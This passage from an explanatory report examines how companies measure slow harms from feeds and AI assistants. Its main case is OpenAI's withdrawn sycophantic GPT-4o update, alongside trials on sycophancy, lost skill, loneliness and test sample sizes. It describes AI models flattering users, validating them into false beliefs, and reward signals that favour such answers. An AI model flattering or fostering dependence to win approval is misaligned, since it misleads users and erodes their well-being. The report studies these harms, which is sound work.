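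The study could also have missed people who had left Facebook because of ads, since it invited participants through their Facebook feeds. Users in the two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that few had left for this reason. If ads reduced Facebook's value to each of its 2.9 billion users by $1 a month, the total loss would be about $35 billion a year, but the study would probably not have found a significant difference. The valuations also assume that other people stay on Facebook, so they may partly reflect the harm of being left out.

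### Why welfare is hard to use as a decision metric

A company might add well-being to its overall evaluation criterion, but an ordinary change moves well-being very little. At 80% power, a test that compares survey answers needs about 15.7/d² respondents per group, where d is the effect in standard deviations, so detecting d = 0.05 takes about 6,300 per group. If a ranking change had a twentieth of the effect of leaving Facebook for five extra weeks, d would be 0.003, and the test would need 1.7 million respondents per group. With a 2% response rate, the company would have to show the survey to 87 million users in each group.

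Platform experts also find well-being hard to move. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being compared with a six-month holdout. Satisfaction with the product is nearly as hard to move, and an internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

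Independent trials have had similar results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25) but had no significant effect on well-being. If the interval for well-being was about as wide, though, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

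In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, comparing five alternative rankings with the usual one over six months. Taken together, the new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. Well-being did not change detectably, but a four-question index of recent experiences on social media worsened by a statistically significant 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The rankings also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two main American parties, so a team would have to weigh that benefit against the worse experiences.

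The experience index probably moved because its questions were closely related to the change. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform's summary that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, for example, but find it hard to raise teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, and general well-being stayed the same. But narrow questions do not always show an effect. Stray and colleagues also put one survey question a week in people's feeds, and those results were all null, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary of the trial.

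Item-level surveys are narrower still. They ask about one post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time, while user-level surveys ask about the whole platform or the person's life. Five of the seven platforms at the ranking workshop already used item-level surveys. These platforms survey a small random sample of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. The predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, but using them can still have an effect within the length of a normal test. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in 15 days. In another Facebook test, a model that predicted dislikes raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%.

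Item-level surveys are sensitive because users rate the same items that the ranking selects, but this also limits what the surveys cover. Someone can find each of 40 short videos worth watching and still regret spending the evening on them. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. On five-point scales, they mostly choose 4 or 5.

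Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. In the 2025 deactivation trial, an exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. A general satisfaction question may miss a harm even when it affects many people. In a trial on the social network Bluesky described by Northwestern University (2026), ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and made it harder for users to judge what other people considered normal. Alternative feeds amplified such content less without hurting users' overall experience of the platform.

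### Retention as a surrogate for welfare

A company that judges welfare by retention is using a surrogate. By Prentice's criterion, users with the same retention would have to be equally well off with and without the change being tested. A tool for limiting screen time breaks this condition if people return as often as before but sleep better. Reminders of what absent users are missing also break it, by leaving people worse off at the same level of retention.

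A surrogate validated against retention is not, by itself, evidence about user welfare, whether the product is a feed or an AI assistant. Suppose a company's two-week surrogate correctly predicted the direction of the change in retention in 190 of 200 year-long tests. Retention rose in half of the tests because the content improved, and in the other half because the product became harder to stop using. If the surrogate was right 95% of the time in each half, its record can't be used to tell which kind of change the next one will be. To connect the surrogate to welfare, the company has to measure welfare in some of its long tests, for instance by offering money to people in a holdout if they leave, as Collis and colleagues did.

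## Approval now and harm later in AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants can ask users to rate every answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. It uses these signals to compare models in online experiments, and uses ratings to train them. Ratings arrive within seconds, but dependence on an assistant or a loss of skill might take weeks or months to develop. A model can therefore do well in a short test and still leave its users worse off. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that users had liked in a test, then withdrew it within days.

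### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in an overall evaluation criterion shape a team's decisions.

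OpenAI's April update added a signal built from users' thumbs ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when agreement isn't warranted.

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

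OpenAI checked the new model in four ways before release. Automated evaluations scored it on tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that malicious users could do and bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

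The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include an evaluation of sycophancy. It decided to follow the test results and launch the model despite the testers' unease.

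The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which engineers had also used to train the model. Those ratings would probably have risen whether the answers had become better or only more pleasing. The results were also averages, which can improve while a minority of users strongly dislikes the change.

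OpenAI's explanation changed slightly within a few days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The fuller account put more emphasis on the lack of a sycophancy evaluation and OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers. The second explanation fits the timing better. Users noticed the flattery within two days, so a test that measured sycophancy directly could probably have caught it without running for months.

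Most of the promised changes follow from the second explanation. OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

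### Return rates after the rollback

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company tested several versions of the ChatGPT update on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure inside the company.

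The newspaper's account differs from OpenAI's on one point. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about HH's sycophancy before the launch, but OpenAI wrote that the problem was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both accounts come from insiders, and there is not enough public evidence to determine which is right.

Approval and daily returns both rose for HH, so a longer test judged on retention might well have supported the decision to launch. But users who return are not necessarily better off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some users returned every day and stayed for many hours.

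The rollback did not end the problem. It restored a late-March version called GG, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It did not introduce a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It had no comparison group, so these estimates do not measure how many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT.

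OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But the company does track how often people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

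The return rate remained important for commercial reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* later cited record numbers of weekly and daily users as evidence of growth.

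Some people preferred GPT-4o for a long time. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Their loyalty could reflect real value, habit or dependence.

### A three-week trial of sycophancy

The GPT-4o episode shows that flattery can help an assistant do well in a test, but OpenAI has published no measurements of how the flattery affected the users who liked it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such effects. The researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. All three assistants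 used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, with different instructions. People in the assistant groups held 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better after talking to it, found it more helpful and felt more understood than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

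The trial found harm on two measures. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends or family. Most preferred people, but on a seven-point scale this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against the neutral group's 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the sycophantic assistant made other people seem less understanding by comparison. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

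The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance. Three of them, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average, showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The result on social satisfaction was exploratory. Participants' time with others and emotional well-being stayed about the same.

It is hard to say whether everyday assistants would have larger or smaller effects. The researchers told the assistant to agree with users and chose topics in which the user was doing something possibly unwise, which probably made the differences larger. On the other hand, unlike many commercial assistants, it kept no memory between conversations. The smaller gap in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, so the trial provides no evidence that this effect grows with use. Feeling understood by the assistant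 was the only session measure that rose over time.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that approval can rise while something users care about declines. Approval was a misleading surrogate for social satisfaction because it rose as satisfaction fell. The decline was small for each person, but it occurred among ordinary adults, and the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or unusually agreeable personalities.

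### High ratings for disempowering conversations

Observational data from a commercial assistant are consistent with the trial. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript usually shows only the risk of harm. An AI model read the conversations and rated the severity of this potential.

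Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software development.

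Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The transcripts suggest that one reason is that people often asked for validation, received it, and built on it in their next message. In some relationship conversations, users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up for the draft would come before that regret. Most of the users who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, so even a later rating might miss the harm.

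The ratings do not prove that disempowering answers cause approval. People who treat the assistant as an authority may rate all of its answers generously, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who do not. Sharma and colleagues found related evidence that does not depend on who leaves ratings. They gave artificial prompts to a preference model, a system that scores answers during training. Although engineers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential. Training on short-term preferences may therefore fail to remove the problem, though some users may want to defer to an assistant.

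### Help now and less persistence afterwards

An assistant can also give correct, welcome answers and leave people less able or less willing to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions in the third. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

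| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People with the assistant solved more fraction problems and gave up less often while they had it, so a short test of the product would have looked like a success. After they lost access, they solved fewer problems than the control group in all three experiments.

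The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The final sample kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so it lost more weak participants from the control group. The second experiment excluded people using an unaided pretest. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment also used a pretest and found significant effects on both measures.

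How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints. The researchers did not assign these uses at random, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for hints. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and co-authors, in which GPT-4 help during mathematics practice lowered school pupils' later unaided scores. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

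These results show that losing an assistant's help causes immediate harm. It is unknown whether the harm lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use. It may also matter less to people who keep their assistant, since many of them will never need to add fractions alone. It matters most for students and for anyone who has to judge whether the assistant's answer is right.

### Chatbots and loneliness

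Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI present themselves as friends or partners, and people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe the psychological consequences as "hotly contested", with claims of better mood and less loneliness but also of emotional dependence.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly varied the mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the topic (personal, impersonal or anything). None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot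 or problematic use.

This null result is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show the effect of using one at all. A comparison between two kinds of voice or text has about 327 people in each group. By the usual formula, that gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for people's starting scores would improve this. The effects in the sycophancy trial were around 0.20, so Fang and colleagues could easily have missed similar ones.

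People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition, but the researchers did not control how much people used it. Someone going through a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and also end the month lonelier, even if the chatbot made no difference.

The longest study, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. In each survey, about 26% to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation or advice about life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated in the following survey.

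Repeated surveys help establish which change came first, and Folk and Dunn also accounted for events such as a breakup or a move. But an unmeasured cause could still produce the pattern. A person whose friendships are slowly weakening might begin to use chatbots before their loneliness peaks. The finding also depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any decline. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which could bias the results if those who dropped out had different experiences. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

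Other observational studies have similar findings and the same limitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In the same project's interviews, people often said they had turned to a companion during grief, loneliness or the breakdown of a relationship, so their distress may explain why they started using it.

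Some experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the Journal of Consumer Research, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a six-week trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either a well-being app called Flourish or a waiting list. The app's chatbot recommends activities such as journalling or paying someone a compliment, and students used it on about 3.5 days a week.

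By the sixth week, students with the app reported positive emotion 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting-list group. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among app users, who also gained a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. Negative emotion, depression, anxiety and stress did not improve significantly.

The trial's design and the researchers' interests limit how much it proves. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the attention the other students received or from their expectations of a benefit. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The researchers tested whether the two groups diverged over time on 11 main measures, and the smallest p-value was 0.013, above the 0.0045 that a strict correction for 11 tests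 would require. Still, the results make it plausible that a chatbot that encourages its users to turn to other people has a different effect from one that mainly agrees with its users.

### Coding activity and released software

For work tools, an early measure of output may overstate the final benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. It measured commits (saved bundles of code changes), projects and finished releases.

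Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write and edit code alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone on a task brought it to 180%. The corresponding gains were only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Judging these tools by commits would have overstated their effect on releases sixfold.

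Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide what to ship. The researchers model output at each stage as a combination of AI-assisted work from the stage before and human effort, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, their estimate implies

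output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than that. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a large early gain can come with a small later one.

The researchers collected data from four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

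Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the estimates could include the effects of starting a new project at the same time. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by confirming that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and comparing their autocomplete estimate with earlier field experiments. The evidence is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison but weaker than a randomised trial. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

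Commits predicted the direction of the change in releases, so using commits as a surrogate would exaggerate the benefit but not reverse the decision. Approval is a riskier surrogate because it moved in the opposite direction from social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial.

### Causal evidence and how long it lasts

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports another randomised trial of a companion chatbot, with 183 people and a control group that played word games. It lasted 21 days, which is typical of experiments in this field. The table sorts the studies by type of comparison.

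| Study | Comparison | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Random assignment** | | |
| Liu and colleagues | AI help or none | 10–15 minutes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three styles of assistant or none | 3 weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 3 weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks |
| Cachia and colleagues | Well-being app or waiting list | 6 weeks |
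| **No random assignment** | | |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with more or less disempowerment potential | Single conversations |
| Folk and Dunn | The same people at four-month intervals | 12 months |
| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters and matched developers a year earlier | Data from 2022 to 2026 |

A randomized trial gives causal evidence only about what it randomly assigns. Fang and colleagues assigned the style of conversation, so their null result for style is experimental, but their finding about heavy use is a correlation. Liu and colleagues assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so differences between those groups are also correlational. The strongest causal evidence of harm is therefore that help from an assistant lowers unaided performance immediately afterwards, and that a sycophantic assistant slightly lowers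 social satisfaction within three weeks.

Only the Flourish trial randomised people for longer than a month, and it tested a specialised app against a waiting list. The evidence on loneliness over a year is observational. None of these trials could detect an effect that emerges after several months, as the full effect of ads on listening did at Pandora. If a harm built up with a half-life of one month, about 38% of it would appear by the end of a three-week trial.

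The later effects could also be smaller than the early ones. Users may tire of flattery, as many ChatGPT users did within two days in April 2025, or learn when to work without help. A three-week trial is too short to show whether a harm will fade or keep growing. Even with a year of surveys, researchers cannot separate the harm caused by a chatbot from the loneliness that led people to use it.

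## Choosing health signals for harms that take months

Companies that release AI assistants cannot wait a year to see how each new model affects its users, so they watch measures that respond within days and roll the model back if one gets worse. This works for crashes and errors but gives little protection against the loneliness, dependence or loss of skill that might develop over months of use.

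Rollout decisions rest on signals available within days, but some harms of AI appear only after months. Few long experiments link the early signals to those harms, so nobody has validated a surrogate for them. Approval and return visits, the most plentiful early signals, can improve while users become worse off. If all of this is true, a rollout whose early signals show no problems is weak evidence that there is no slow harm.

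### Objections and replies

By the time a harm appears in month six, everyone has the new model and there is no control group left. Companies keep watching after a rollout ends and can still undo it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but users had noticed the flattery almost at once. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why slow harms are hard to see. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no clear record. Cause and effect are hard to separate, as in the studies of chatbots and loneliness. Testers can also score an answer in a repeatable way, but to measure a change in a person they must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period.

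The claim that slow harms exist has the weakest support of the four. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised and then gradually eroded productivity and expertise. Older technologies have had similar effects. For example, people who rely on GPS get worse at navigating on their own. But Li and colleagues warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself, since repetition also helps people learn and can provide real support. Nobody has shown in a randomised trial that an assistant causes a harm that appears only after several months. The argument requires only that such a harm be likely enough to be worth checking for, though, and the evidence on skill and social satisfaction supports that.

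Netflix's two-week and two-month decisions agreed about 95% of the time, but both concerned viewing, so their agreement doesn't show that an early signal can predict harm to health. Participants in the 2026 workshop told Sigerson and colleagues that a company cannot validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Most randomised trials of chatbots have lasted only a few weeks, so they lack the late outcomes needed for validation. These outcomes are missing even for learning, which schools already measure. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that no long-term study had yet shown the real effects of generative AI on learning.

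Even if approval and welfare moved together in 95 of 100 releases, a company would still need some other signal to find the remaining five. Training may also make the two diverge more often. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers train on ratings of single answers because these are plentiful, while outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal arrive late and are hard to observe. If a developer then tests the model with more ratings, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o, the tests can miss the same harms that the training ratings missed.

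Most releases may cause no slow harm, but how much a clean rollout should reassure the company depends on how many cases of harm the test could have found.

### How many users the test needs

Suppose that, over six months, a serious harm such as a mental health crisis affects 1 in 10,000 users of the old model and 2 in 10,000 users of the new one. These rates are assumptions, chosen because a doubling of a rare harm is the kind of effect a company would most want to catch. For rare events, the usual sample-size formula for 5% significance and 80% power simplifies to

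n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000 users per group

The company would expect about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the treatment group.

Suppose only 5% of those cases have surfaced by day 14. The difference between the groups is then 20 times smaller and its square is 400 times smaller, but the variance is only 20 times smaller, so the test needs 20 times as many users, or about 4.7 million per group. Unreported cases have the same effect. If only one affected user in ten reports the harm, the test needs ten times as many users again.

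| When the company looks | Share of six-month cases it sees | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Month six | 100% | 235,000 |
| When half the cases have surfaced | 50% | 470,000 |
| Day 14 | 5% | 4.7 million |
| Day 14, one case in ten reported | 0.5% | 47 million |

A very large service could fill two groups of 4.7 million. OpenAI's published figures imply that ChatGPT has about 800 million users, so the two groups would be 1.2% of them. Finding out who was harmed is harder, because a crisis at home usually doesn't appear in a log the way a crash does.

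If a company judged the 235,000-user test on day 14, it would expect about one case in the control group and two in the treatment group, and its chance of a significant result would be 10% at most. If its staff had believed before the test that there was a 10% chance the new model doubled the harm, a nonsignificant result on day 14 should lower their estimate only to about 9%. A nonsignificant result from a test with 80% power should lower it to about 2%.

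A company can test with fewer users if it accepts more false alarms. With a one-sided test at the 20% level, the day-14 comparison needs 1.7 million users per group instead of 4.7 million. But the test would flag one harmless model in five, and Meta's engineers have found that people start to ignore checks that often raise false alarms.

A company could also study only the people most at risk. Suppose 2% of users, such as those who talk to the assistant about personal troubles every night, account for half of all cases. Their six-month rate would be 25 in 10,000 on the old model and 50 in 10,000 on the new one, and a test restricted to them would need about 9,400 people per group, which is few enough to interview. But the company would be experimenting on the people it has most reason to protect. It would also have to define the group before the test, because Li and colleagues note that poorly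 designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings.

### Comparing the signals

Counting the harm itself takes so many users or so much time that companies need other signals. The table compares five signals by how quickly each can be measured, how closely it is linked to slow harm, and how a team could improve its value without helping anyone.

| Signal | First reading | Link to slow harm | Easy ways to game it |
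|---|---|---|---|
| Measured model behaviour | Hours, before release | Plausible but unvalidated | Train on the test questions |
| Independent task success | Days with the assistant, weeks without it | Close for lost skill, weak for loneliness | Choose easy tasks |
| Repeated user surveys | Weeks to months | Close for harms that people notice | Soften the questions, lose unhappy respondents |
| Incident reports | Days to years | Real cases, but few slow ones | Make reporting difficult |
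| Outcomes in a holdout | Six months or more | The harm itself | Choose which outcomes to count or publish |

Measured model behaviour means scoring what the model writes. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models against a design code written with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. The code forbids an assistant to flatter users, claim a personal life, present itself as a replacement for human company, or use tricks to prolong a conversation. The test has 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks for violations. About a third of the messages are taken directly from real conversations, and the rest are rewritten from them. The lowest violation rate fell from 27.2% in April 2026 (GPT-5.5) to 13.8% in September (Grok 4.7).

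Such a test would have been useful for the GPT-4o update, because it can run before any user sees the model. It could also be somewhat hard to game. The researchers published the opening messages in May but withheld 229 longer conversations. The two models with the lowest violation rates on the public messages, both released in September, also had the lowest rates on the withheld conversations, so their progress was not limited to the published messages. However, rates were higher in the longer conversations, which suggests that scoring only first replies understates the problem.

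Nobody has shown that a lower violation rate means less harm, for example that users of a model with a 14% rate are less lonely after six months than users of one with a 27% rate. Some rules, such as the ban on using "we" to imply shared humanity, may matter little. The test also leaves out things like notifications and time limits because they belong to the product and not to a single reply. A company could estimate how much each rule matters by comparing changes in behaviour with later outcomes across many long experiments, but it would need at least as many experiments as rules. The test covers nine rules, so if each major release provided one long comparison and releases came every five months, this would take almost four years.

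Independent task success is success that someone other than the user judges, preferably when the assistant is not there to help. At Bing, a measure of whether people completed their searches showed a problem long before people began returning less often. For an assistant, the company might check whether the code it wrote still runs a week later, or whether a student can solve a similar problem alone. The second check matters more for slow harm, as the experiments on fractions and reading showed. According to Axios, OpenAI has released the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving among students who use ChatGPT. Unaided performance is hard to game because it is difficult to improve without teaching people something, but it gives no information about dependence or isolation.

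Repeated surveys can cover those harms. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists questionnaires for loneliness and well-being, and newer ones for emotional attachment to chatbots, compulsive use and behavioural dependency. The surveys have to follow the same people, and they can understate the harm if the people affected are more likely to drop out. Suppose a new model makes 10% of users much lonelier, compared with 5% on the old one, and that half of the lonelier users in each group stop answering, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The survey would find rates of 6.5% and 3.2%, a gap of 3.3 points instead of the true 5.

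Conversation logs could supplement surveys. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation, perhaps out of curiosity, with one who does so in ten weekly conversations. The amount of text is similar, but the weekly pattern may indicate a higher risk. A company could track such patterns for every user without asking them any questions. However, it could miss people who have a problem but never mention it, and it would be inferring users' state of mind from private messages.

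Incident reports are the only signal that starts from an actual injury, such as a hospital admission or a lawsuit, and one serious report can justify action without any statistics. They are poorly suited to slow harms, which often involve no single event to report and which people may not blame on the assistant. Reports may also double after a newspaper article without the harm becoming more common, and a company that makes its reporting form hard to find will receive fewer reports from equally harmed users.

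The fast signals therefore have the weakest proven link to slow harm. It is sensible to let bad results on them block a release, but not to treat good results as proof of safety. If a new model flatters users more than its predecessor, the company has a reason to stop the release, even if nobody has yet measured the long-term harm from flattery.

### Holdouts when models last five months

Outcomes in a holdout are the strongest evidence, but companies replace AI models too quickly for the usual design. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A six-month comparison of Fable 5 with its predecessor would still have been running when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.

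A company could keep a random group on the old model while everyone else moves from one release to the next. Like other cumulative holdouts, this would show whether the upgrades together left people better off, but not which model caused a bad result.

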